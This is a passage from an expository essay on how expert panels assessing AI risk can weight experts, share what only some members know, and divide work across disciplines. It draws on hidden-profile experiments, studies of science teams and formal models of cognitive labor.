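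The researchers also left out some links between the four factors. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed, but the model doesn't include this effect or how defenders would respond. The researchers did calculate a total from each expert's own figures before combining the results, which preserves any connections that expert had in mind. But this method requires every expert to estimate every factor, so it gives up the division of labor that splitting the question was meant to allow.

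Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method still has an advantage over Carlsmith's, because researchers can check its estimates against yearly losses. If a model implies that AI should increase the damage tenfold and losses stay flat, they will know something is wrong. Murray and colleagues think the same method could work for loss of control, but researchers would have no yearly losses to check those estimates against.

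### Should better experts count for more?

SaferAI gave its nine human experts equal weight. The main alternative is the Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specializes in risk. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. They give ranges as well as best guesses. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true value. Experts earn weight mainly by being accurate in this sense and, to a lesser degree, by giving narrow ranges, but narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

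Cooke's method has done better than equal weights in most comparisons. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison favors Cooke's method because it uses the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

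A larger analysis, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), used 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. The simplest method was to give everyone's best guess equal weight. In the working version of the paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report how much better the other methods predicted the true values:

| Method | Improvement |
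|---|---|
| Combine experts' full ranges, with equal weights | 29% |
| Combine experts' best guesses, weighted by performance | 43% |
| Combine experts' full ranges, weighted by performance | 58% |

The 29% is useful for organizers without test questions, since they can get it just by asking experts how unsure they are and using the answers.

Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his colleagues, who have an interest in the method. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier questioned whether its advantage would hold on questions not used to set the weights, but he had only a few studies to work with. Other researchers think equal weights often do about as well for best guesses, and Cooke's method helps mainly with ranges. Performance weights still seem worth the trouble when organizers can write good test questions, as they could for the ice-sheet experts.

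SaferAI could probably have done this too, for example by asking about attack figures due out soon. For Carlsmith's argument, organizers could write test questions about AI progress and how fast firms adopt new systems, which would help with the steps on timelines and incentives. They would struggle to write any about disempowerment, because it has never happened, and someone's record on the early steps may not carry over to it. Since short-run accuracy and worry about AI were almost unrelated in the 2022 tournament, weighting its forecasters by accuracy would probably have changed little.

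## Whether mixed research teams combine what they know

SaferAI let its cybersecurity experts discuss their estimates so that they could share evidence. Multidisciplinary panels also depend on members telling one another what they know. Psychologists have tested whether groups do this in experiments since the 1980s, with mostly discouraging results. Researchers who study real scientific projects have measured how much mixed teams publish and how often their work is cited, but have seldom checked whether the members combined their knowledge.

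### When the best answer is spread across the group

Suppose a virologist, an economist and a machine-learning researcher must advise on whether a company should release an AI system. All three have read the company's safety report, which contains four reasons to release the system and one not to. Each also knows two reasons against release, from their own field, that the others don't know. Each panelist knows four reasons for release and three against, and so arrives at the meeting in favor. Together they know four reasons for and seven against, so if all the reasons carry equal weight, they should advise against release. They will discover this only if they tell each other the reasons from their own fields.

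Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. The numbers in the example come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which reported the first experiment of this kind. Groups of four university students were asked to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person, so the group still had all the facts between them.

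Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not help. In one version, where the descriptions also left out most of B's bad points, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterward, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. After these discussions, the students remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known beforehand. The researchers had warned them that other members might have facts they lacked.

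Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others, a fact known to only one of them has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all three has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). Stasser and Titus describe a second bias, in which people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In the example of the AI system, both biases favor release.

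The students' job was easier than a panel's in one respect, because they could identify the best candidate by combining their lists and comparing them, and any of them was competent to draw that conclusion. On a panel, a virologist's facts may mean little to an economist, and there is no simple rule for weighing a fact about viruses against one about competition between firms. On the other hand, the students took part to meet a course requirement, and they had to rely on memory because the researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, whereas panelists have months and can look things up.

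### What helps groups share

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies involving more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts did better. The share of discussion spent on those facts mattered less, and whether groups talked face to face or through computers made no difference.

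*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A panel that spends its first meeting reviewing what everyone has already read may become friendlier, but the review probably won't improve its answer.

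Later experiments suggest that even if groups exchanged all the relevant information, almost half would still choose wrongly, because people judge new facts partly by whether they fit the choice they have already made. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that both the group's discussion of information and each member's own processing of it need to be thorough and unbiased.

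*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, lists several ways to get group members to mention more of what only they know. One is to ask them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. Another is to tell members who is expert in what, probably because they then take an unfamiliar fact more seriously and know whom to ask for more.

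Disagreement is on the same list, though the first experiment offers little evidence that it helps. Stasser and Titus expected groups divided between B and C to look more closely at A, but only 12% of those groups chose him. In the seven groups with divided information that chose A, at least two members had favored him from the start. Seven groups are too few to prove much, but a lone dissenter on a panel may need an ally to persuade the others.

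An organizer can also appoint someone to argue against the group's favored option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more ill feeling, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the members' initial information is more misleading.

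In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the suspect in a crime. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best, but when each member had clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best. The strangers seem to have added up their opinions, whereas people who knew each other pooled their clues. A new multidisciplinary panel often resembles the groups that did worse, because its members are strangers who know different things.

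### Many disciplines and many universities

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, examined 62 multi-year scientific projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to lecture slides by Klemmer (2009), *Collaboration on the Web*, the project leaders filled in questionnaires about who took part, how they coordinated their work, and what they achieved, including new knowledge, new tools and training for students.

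Projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many successes as other projects, but those whose leaders came from more universities reported fewer and were less well coordinated. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

Cummings and Kiesler's larger study of 491 projects, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007), found that projects achieved more if the researchers divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge with one another. Projects spread over more universities did less of this and achieved less. According to their statistical analysis, the lack of coordination explained the poorer results. If that is right, organizers can do something about the problem of distance. But nobody assigned projects to universities at random, and projects that need many universities may be harder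 to begin with.

A third study compared 3,911 pairs of collaborators. According to its abstract, in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, people who had worked together before had stronger working ties and were less hindered by distance and differences in discipline. This fits the experiment with the crime clues. It also means that differences in discipline hindered individual pairs, although the first study found no harm to projects as a whole.

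The questionnaires may explain the discrepancy. A biologist and a computer scientist can share a grant, publish separately in their own journals and train students in their own fields. Their project leader can truthfully report plenty of new knowledge even if neither used anything the other knew. So the finding that having many disciplines did no harm could hold even if the disciplines had little to do with each other.

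In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, Cummings and colleagues later used publication records instead of self-reports to follow 549 research groups from before their projects began until five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but each additional member added less in groups that spanned more disciplines or institutions. By this measure, mixing disciplines does have a drawback, which grows with group size. Most AI panels are large and multidisciplinary, with members from many institutions.

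### Unusual combinations and citations

Uzzi and three colleagues looked for signs of mixing in 17.9 million papers from all fields (*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, 2013). For every pair of works cited in a paper, they noted which journals the two had appeared in. They then compared how often each pair of journals was cited together in a given year's papers with how often that would have happened by chance.

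To estimate how common each pair of journals would be by chance, they had a computer shuffle the links between papers while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair then gets a score, which is positive if the pair is more common than chance and negative if it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

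The researchers then described each paper in two ways. Its median score indicates how conventional its references are on the whole, and a paper counted as highly conventional if this was in the upper half of all papers. Its 10th-percentile score indicates whether it also contains some unusual pairs, and a paper counted as novel if this was below zero. Finally, they checked which papers became "hits", meaning that they were among the 5% with the most citations after eight years:

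| References | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% were hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers were therefore most successful when they combined mostly familiar references with a few unusual pairs. Nearly 50% of papers with three or more authors contained unusual pairs, compared with about 36% of single-author papers, and the teams' references were just as conventional overall.

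Uzzi and his colleagues counted authors, not disciplines, so their results don't directly support interdisciplinary teams, though they are often taken that way. Three chemists from the same department would count as a team. An unusual pair of journals is also not the same as a pair from different fields. In the 1990s, only 40% of the pairs that crossed disciplines were rarer than expected by chance, since some fields often borrow from each other. A paper can also cite two fields without usefully connecting them.

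Leahey, Beckman and Stanko came closer to measuring interdisciplinary work in a 2017 study of almost 900 scientists at research centers and their 32,000 articles. They accounted for the similarity between the fields each scientist drew on. Scientists who combined more distant fields published fewer papers but received more citations. They may have published less because the work was harder or because reviewers were unsure how to judge it.

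Size and variety do not guarantee success in journals either. The University of Surrey's *Bigger and more diverse isn't always better* (2023) describes an analysis of 1.4 million papers in which large teams often had more impact but struggled to get into top-tier journals.

Even if mixing fields did earn teams more citations, this would not show that their answers were right. Scientists cite a paper because it is useful, surprising, well known or wrong. A larger team also has more colleagues and former students who know its work. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a wrong date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers, and that date was widely repeated for almost three years. Citations are better evidence of correctness in fields such as particle physics, where later work soon exposes a false result.

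### Measuring integration

Studies of mixed teams often don't distinguish between output, influence and integration. Output is what a team produces, such as papers, software and trained students. Influence is how much other people use that work. Integration means that the team's answer draws on knowledge from each field, so it would have been worse if any field had been missing. A panel that hasn't combined its members' knowledge can still publish a long report that governments widely quote.

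Researchers measure output and influence because these are easy to count. *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee, found that evaluations of scientific teams rely heavily on publications and pay too little attention to how the teams work. The committee concluded that the science of team science is "not yet well developed". Much of its advice comes from research on teams in general, such as those in companies and the military, and it warns that the findings may not apply to scientists.

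The committee also explains why there are so few large studies of scientific teams. Funders pay for teams to do research but rarely for anyone to study them. Scientists are busy, hard to get into one room, and sometimes skeptical of surveys and interviews. (A physicist who thinks a questionnaire about trust is worthless is trespassing a little too.)

Researchers have three main ways to study how teams integrate what they know, and none measures integration directly in a real project. They can examine reference lists, as Uzzi and his colleagues did, which shows what the authors cited but not how they used it. They can give team members questionnaires. Some subjects, such as conflict, have a widely accepted questionnaire, though the National Academies notes that there is no agreed measure of how cohesive a team is or how well it performs. Researchers can also measure what collaborations achieve,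 but of the at least 89 measures devised for this, only 16 come with evidence that they are reliable.

One of the better established questionnaires covers what psychologists call a transactive memory system, in which members know who knows what and rely on each other for it. Levy and Varley say trespassers lack something close to this, and something similar helped the groups in the hidden-profile experiments. But members can wrongly feel that they know whom to ask, so a high score does not prove that a team has integrated its knowledge.

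Only the experiments directly measure whether groups combine what their members know, because the researchers hand out the facts and know what the group should conclude from them. They are therefore the best available evidence that groups tend to neglect what only one member knows. But they only work for questions with a known answer, which excludes the questions governments most want panels on AI to address.

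The committee sensibly recommends choosing members after working out what the task requires, developing a shared vocabulary, writing down how the team will work, and regularly reviewing what went well and badly. It says only that these practices "offer the potential" to improve results, though a shared vocabulary would at least help with ambiguous words such as "capable". The National Academies' previous report, from 2015, made the more specific suggestion that funders require every interdisciplinary proposal to explain how the researchers would integrate their perspectives and methods throughout the project. Governments could ask the same of a panel before appointing it.

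### A panel that writes a review

Unlike nearly all these teams, an AI panel runs no joint experiment that could reveal a misunderstanding between its two halves. In a laboratory team, a misunderstanding may mean that equipment doesn't work or measurements don't agree. A panel can still publish the two halves' paragraphs side by side, as the IPCC did with those on the past and future in its chapters on Antarctic ice.

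A panel's evidence is also mostly published, so in principle every member could read all of it, and forgetting should matter less than it did for the students. Yet the IPCC's Asia chapter overlooked what other IPCC scientists had written about ice. Often, what only one member knows is a sense of which papers her field takes seriously, more than any particular fact, and she may not think to mention it until someone relies on a paper her field doesn't take seriously.

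Discussion favors widely shared knowledge even more when a panel is large and its mix of fields is uneven. The UN panel has 32 computer scientists and one physician. If each member had a 10% chance of raising any point they know, a point known to all 32 computer scientists would come up 97% of the time, and one known only to the physician would come up 10% of the time. Real discussions are not so random, and a good chair can ask the physician directly. But without such an effort, adding one specialist from a missing field does little to change the discussion.

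Panelists who know one another would probably share their knowledge more easily, but choosing people who have already worked together would increase the overlap between AI panels. A panel could instead recruit new people and give them time to get acquainted before drafting. The UN panel's three days in person gave its members some of that time, though Cummings and Kiesler's results suggest that meetings matter less than dividing responsibility clearly and having the people responsible exchange knowledge regularly.

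When experts give estimates before any discussion, as in the Delphi method, each has a position to defend, and the experiments suggest that people then discount facts that don't fit it. Organizers could reduce this problem by collecting the evidence each expert considers important and circulating it to everyone before asking for estimates. The experts would still answer alone, but they would first see facts that only some of them had known.

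Nobody seems to have measured how well a panel on AI combines its members' knowledge, but a first attempt would not be difficult. Before the first meeting, each member could privately list the findings from their own field that matter most to the panel's question and that colleagues in other fields probably don't know. An outsider could later check how many of these findings reached the report, and ask the people who wrote the summary which of their conclusions would change without those findings. Using most of the findings would not show that the panel had combined them correctly, but a panel that used hardly any could not easily claim to speak for all its members' fields.

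## Mathematical models of how scientists should divide their work

Because it is hard to measure how well real panels combine knowledge, philosophers and economists have also studied the division of scientific work with equations and simulated scientists. Most of their models describe people trying competing approaches to the same question. On a panel answering a composite question, each member instead supplies part of the answer, and every part has to be right.

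### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990) pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that if the evidence slightly favors one of two theories, rational scientists who follow it will all work on that theory, leaving the other undeveloped if the favorite fails. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks the scientific community was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

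He made the puzzle precise by imagining chemists who can choose between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success for a given number of chemists. That chance is zero if nobody uses the method, rises as chemists join, and levels off at a maximum.

Suppose there are ten researchers, and the chances of success with n people are:

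- Method 1: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)
- Method 2: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The first person to use a method raises its chance of success to half its maximum, and each additional person closes half of the remaining gap. If all ten use method 1, which is better for any given number of people, they have a 0.599 chance of finding the structure. The tenth person adds almost nothing to method 1 but would have a 0.2 chance of success working alone on method 2. Moving that person to method 2 raises the chance that at least one method succeeds to 0.679. The best split is six people on method 1 and four on method 2, which gives a chance of 0.744.

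These figures assume that the two methods succeed or fail independently. Kitcher instead assumed that they can't both work, to simplify the algebra. On that assumption, five and five is slightly better than six and four, but dividing the group is still far better than keeping it together.

He also assumed that anyone can recognize a correct answer once a method delivers it. This assumption matters more for AI panels than the exact split does. If the chemists couldn't tell which of two proposed structures was right, a second method would often leave them with two answers and no way to choose between them.

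### How credit can divide a community

Four of the ten researchers will move to the weaker method without being ordered to if they all care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used a successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Kitcher compares this to a lottery in which a ticket is worth less the more people hold one. With all ten on method 1, each has about a 6% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to method 2 would have a 20% chance. Researchers keep switching until nobody can gain by moving, which happens when six are on method 1, each with a 9.8% chance, and four are on method 2, each with a 9.4% chance.

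In general, when N researchers choose between two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them end up on method 1, which here is exactly six. If both methods can succeed and a coin toss decides which group gets the only prize, the stable split is seven and three instead, which lowers the chance of finding the structure slightly, to 0.737.

Self-interest works less well if a method needs many people before it achieves much. In Kitcher's second type of return function, a method's chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as people join. Suppose 100 researchers have the same two ceilings as before, but each method needs 40 people to reach its ceiling. One person who switched from method 1 to method 2 would have less than a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory of 20 switched together, each member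 would have a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit if laboratory directors can move whole teams.

Michael Strevens refined the account of rewards in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argues that this suits discoveries that benefit society only once, since finding the structure of a molecule a second time adds little. He also considers a scheme called Marge, in which scientists earn credit according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. Under Marge, the ten researchers divide evenly between the two methods, because a sixth person on method 1 would add less than one percentage point to its chance of success, while the fifth on method 2 adds 1.25. An even split is the best possible if the two methods can't both work.

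Either scheme works only if the researchers know a lot. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects under Marge. The projects could reach equally high chances of success, but the harder one needed more people. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most took the harder project, as they should have. When each could see only about a third of the way across the simulated world, most took the easier one, because scientists who can't see that a project is crowded have no reason to leave it. When they could see still less, none took the harder one.

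Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the defense of the priority rule also assumes published findings hold up when others repeat the studies. The rule discourages scientists from checking, because they get little credit for confirming someone else's result. That is a serious problem for a panel, whose members have to use findings from other fields that they can't check themselves.

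### When both tasks must succeed

Now change one assumption. Suppose that the two tasks are no longer rival methods but the biological and machine-learning parts of a composite question. The ten researchers can answer it only if both parts succeed. The return functions are the same as before, and the two successes are again unrelated:

| People on tasks 1 and 2 | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that both succeed |
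|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.599 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.679 | 0.120 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.744 | 0.221 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.744 | 0.225 |

The best split is now five and five, and the chance of an answer is only 0.225. (Before rounding, six and four is still slightly better for rival methods.) With unlimited researchers, the chance would reach 0.76 for rival methods but only 0.24 for complementary tasks, because adding people can't compensate for a part of the question that is intrinsically hard.

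In this example the best splits are close, but the reasons for dividing the group differ. A second rival method guards against the failure of the first, so a community without it still has a 60% chance of success, while a community that leaves out a necessary part has no chance. Kitcher's model therefore gives a good reason to let people pursue unpopular approaches, but it doesn't by itself justify a panel with a biologist, an economist and a computer scientist. The argument for that panel has to be that the question needs all three.

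Even the lower figure leaves out the work of combining the parts. Suppose combining them is a third task, with a 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of success when n people work on it, and the ten researchers can work on any of the three. The best division puts four people on one task and three on each of the others, which gives a 0.090 chance of a full answer. If five people work on each part and nobody combines them, the question will remain unanswered even if both parts are done well.

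The incentives also change. If all ten share the credit for a full answer equally, everyone benefits from the split that makes one most likely. But if the credit goes to whoever publishes on a part, nobody has a selfish reason to take on the third task, joining the parts. Kitcher's chemists can reach a good division of labor by pursuing credit, but a panel's organizers have to assign and reward that task.

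### Simulated scientists on a landscape

In Kitcher's model, scientists know how promising each method is before they start. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to find out. The landscape is a 101 by 101 grid whose opposite edges connect, so a scientist who walks off one side returns on the other. Each square represents a way of studying a topic, including the question, instruments and background theory, and its height represents how significant the results would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. The scientists start on the flat part and see only what they or others have explored.

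Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 simulations, while ten followers never did. Even 200 followers found both in only 12% of simulations, because many circled along one another's trails. Groups of only mavericks did far better than groups of only controls or only followers. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, which seemed to support mixing adventurous scientists with cautious ones.

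Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that much of this came from mistakes in the program. According to the published rule, controls on flat ground should usually keep walking in a straight line. In the actual code, they stood still 98% of the time. Alexander and colleagues found implementation errors in two of the three strategies, and showed how badly the controls had done by testing scientists with even simpler rules:

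| Ten scientists who | Found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the original control rule | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walked in straight lines and never tried to climb | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed | 98.9% | 249 |

The random walkers' one advantage was that they could tell which way was up once they reached a hill. Alexander and colleagues point out that this surely can't explain why the walkers were 24 times as fast. They also object that Weisberg and Muldoon compared too few strategies, and that on more rugged landscapes, learning from others helps only in particular circumstances. The features that determine whether it helps may be impossible to know in advance.

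Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that earlier models made implausible assumptions about how scientists choose their next project. The simulated scientists could move only to approaches close to their current ones, whereas real scientists can take up quite different work after reading about it. In Thoma's own model, groups that include both scientists who look for new approaches and scientists who develop known ones do better than groups with only one kind, provided the scientists are not too inflexible or too ignorant of work unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, adds that learning from others and having diverse ways of searching help only if the problem is hard enough.

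The idea that a scientific community needs both explorers and developers therefore still stands, but the original simulation is poor evidence for it. These models also don't show that a panel should include people from many fields. Such a panel has to combine results from different fields, whereas nobody in the models has to combine a result from one hill with a result from the other.

### When less communication helps

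In his 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked how much scientists should tell one another. Like Miller, he used doctors' mistake about the cause of stomach ulcers as an example. In his simulations, scientists choose between two treatments, test the one they currently think is better, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. They then update their beliefs and choose again.

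Early bad luck can end research on a good treatment. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 50.1%. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the new treatment has about a 46% chance of curing fewer than half. If every scientist hears about such a result at once, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some will keep testing the new treatment longer. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better treatment. Scientists who were very confident at the start had a similar effect, because they didn't give up after a few bad results. However, a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected might never settle the question.

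Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how widely this holds in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found the benefit only in a narrow range of cases, where the community is small, the treatments are almost equally good and each test provides little data. If the new treatment instead cured 55% of patients, a trial with 1,000 patients would have less than a one in a thousand chance of making it look worse than the old one. Unlucky results would then be too rare to mislead the community, so sharing results quickly would save time with little risk.

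Some questions about AI probably fall in the range where Zollman's model favors less communication, because the evidence is thin and there are few specialists. That is another reason to collect members' judgments and evidence before they discuss them, but not a reason to keep the biologists and computer scientists apart. The scientists in Zollman's model can all test either treatment themselves, so they lose only some data when they hear less from colleagues. An economist who hears nothing from a virologist, however, may have no other way to learn what the virologist knows.

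### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page are often cited as having proved that diverse groups beat groups of experts. They published their theorem in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best, and everyone agrees on how good each one is. A problem solver starts at some solution and moves to better ones until they get stuck. In a group, another member then takes over from that point, and the group stops when nobody can improve on what it has. The theorem needs these assumptions:

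- No problem solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- From any solution except the best, at least one type of problem solver can find an improvement.
- One type is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page show that if an organizer draws enough candidates at random from all the types, for some group size a randomly chosen group of them will do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers.

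The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that with enough candidates, the best performers are all copies of the single best type. They get stuck in the same places, so a hundred of them do no better than one. A large enough random group contains every type, and the second assumption guarantees that such a group always finds the best solution. The theorem therefore compares a group that is certain to succeed with what is in effect a single person. Thompson considers this mathematically trivial and irrelevant to diversity in real groups. She also gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. For the theorem to hold, it must also assume that different solutions have different values.

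Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that adding that assumption repairs the theorem. Thompson had also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's simulations did well because of random choice, not diversity. Daniel Singer disputed this in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. Hong and Page used a landscape on which the value of one solution does not help predict the value of its neighbors. On smoother landscapes, where someone who is good at one part of the problem is likely to be good at the rest, groups of the best performers can beat random ones.

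Thompson is right that the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem still makes the modest but useful point that a second person who gets stuck in all the same places as the first adds nothing. That is a fair criticism of a panel of 32 computer scientists, if they do think alike. But the theorem can't show that 32 people from different fields would answer the question, because it assumes that someone can always improve on the current answer and that everyone will recognize the improvement. The model doesn't cover two panelists who disagree about whether an argument for AI catastrophe is an improvement on the last one.

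### Specialists who need one another

Some recent models come closer to what a panel does. According to *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025), the general condition for dividing a task is that people can profitably split it into subtasks and recombine the results. The recent models examine what happens when either splitting or recombining is difficult.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no choices about a project, such as developing a drug. In the main version, a team has the expertise to explore only ten of the choices. For the other ten, it can copy a more successful team or consult an AI system, which advises on half of the 20 choices. One version of the AI gives every team the same advice, which is to copy the best-performing team on those choices.

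Whether this uniform advice helps depends on how cleanly the project divides in two. In the main simulations, the value of each choice depends on ten choices, including itself. If at least eight of these are in the same half of the project, moderate use of the AI improves the final results. If seven or fewer are, the advice helps little, and heavy use does harm. What worked for the best team may not suit a team that made different choices in the other half. A different AI, which looked at a team's whole approach and suggested the single most useful change, helped under a much wider range of conditions, though Fazelpour and colleagues call this design highly idealized.

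A panel can make the same mistake without using any AI. If its members adopt the best available chapter on biology and the best available chapter on economics, the two may rest on incompatible assumptions about how capable AI will be. A panel on AI catastrophe has no score for its overall result, whereas the simulated teams can always tell whether a borrowed idea improves theirs. The teams reject any idea that doesn't, and lose only the time they spent trying it.

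*Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how problems in one field depend on results from another. Its simulated scientists face 510 problems in five fields, with 1,097 links from one problem to another that has to be solved first. Most of the scientists are specialists, and two in each simulation are intermediaries who work across fields. A community with specialists in mathematics, chemistry and biology solved 134 problems. A larger community, which also had physicists and computer scientists and was given twice as many steps, solved 360. Each community solved exactly the problems it could reach through the fields it had.

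The intermediaries didn't make up for the missing fields. In the smaller community, they contacted all eight specialists but wrote no papers with them. No attempt to replicate a published result succeeded in either community. Wu and colleagues ran only two exploratory simulations and built the dependence between fields into the model, so the results illustrate that dependence rather than reveal it. The model still represents a composite question better than Kitcher's chemists do, and a panel answering such a question can't make up for a missing biologist with better networking.

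Someone also has to combine the specialists' work. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models how firms organize knowledge and how this affects voters. In its example of a port, customs officers and crane operators can each concentrate on their own jobs only because a coordinator works out how inspections, berths and rail departures fit together. Bonomi measures this linking work by the probability that two randomly chosen pieces of required knowledge come from different fields. The probability is 0.5 for a task that draws equally on two fields and 0.8 for one that draws equally on five, as the question of AI catastrophe roughly does.

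In the model, that means 0.8 units of linking work for every unit of work on the parts, or 44% of the total. The exact share depends on how Bonomi defines the work, and nobody has measured it for a panel, but it suggests that the usual arrangement, in which someone writes the summary at the end, devotes far too little work to linking. Bonomi also assumes that expertise in one field can't compensate for missing knowledge in another when an issue needs both. His coordinators know a little about several fields, much like Collins and Evans's interactional experts. He assumes they can work out how the parts fit together, which is reasonable for a port.

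### Using the models to design a panel

The models are too simple to determine how many economists a panel needs. They are more useful for checking whether a reason for appointing someone makes sense. An organizer should first decide whether a new member would offer another way of answering a question the panel already covers, or would cover a part of the problem that it doesn't.

A second method is useful when a claim is disputed and the evidence for it is noisy. To assess the claim that training gives AI systems unintended goals, a panel could ask one group to review experiments and another to work from theory, and have them share their findings only after each has reached a view. Kitcher's model supports keeping both groups even if most members prefer one approach, and Zollman's gives some support for waiting to share findings. Kitcher's point about critical mass suggests that the less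 popular approach may need several people rather than one token dissenter.

When a panel lacks expertise on parts of a question, covering every relevant field matters much more than adding members. Suppose ten panelists must get five equally difficult component claims right, each from a different field, and n members from a field have a 1 − 0.5ⁿ chance of getting its claim right. With two members per field, the chance of getting all five right is about 24%. With six from one field and one from each of the others, it is about 6%, and if any field has nobody, it is zero. The zero is too low, since panelists can read and consult outsiders, but the comparison shows that a panel with only one biologist gains little from a sixth computer scientist. Even with all five claims right, the panel would still need people with the time and the explicit task of working out how they fit together.

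The models help least with judging how a panel combines its findings, because each gives its researchers a test for success. Kitcher's chemists can recognize the right structure, Hong and Page's problem solvers agree on which solution is better, and Fazelpour and colleagues' teams can see when a change has improved their project. The models give no reason to expect that a panel without such a test will combine its findings correctly.
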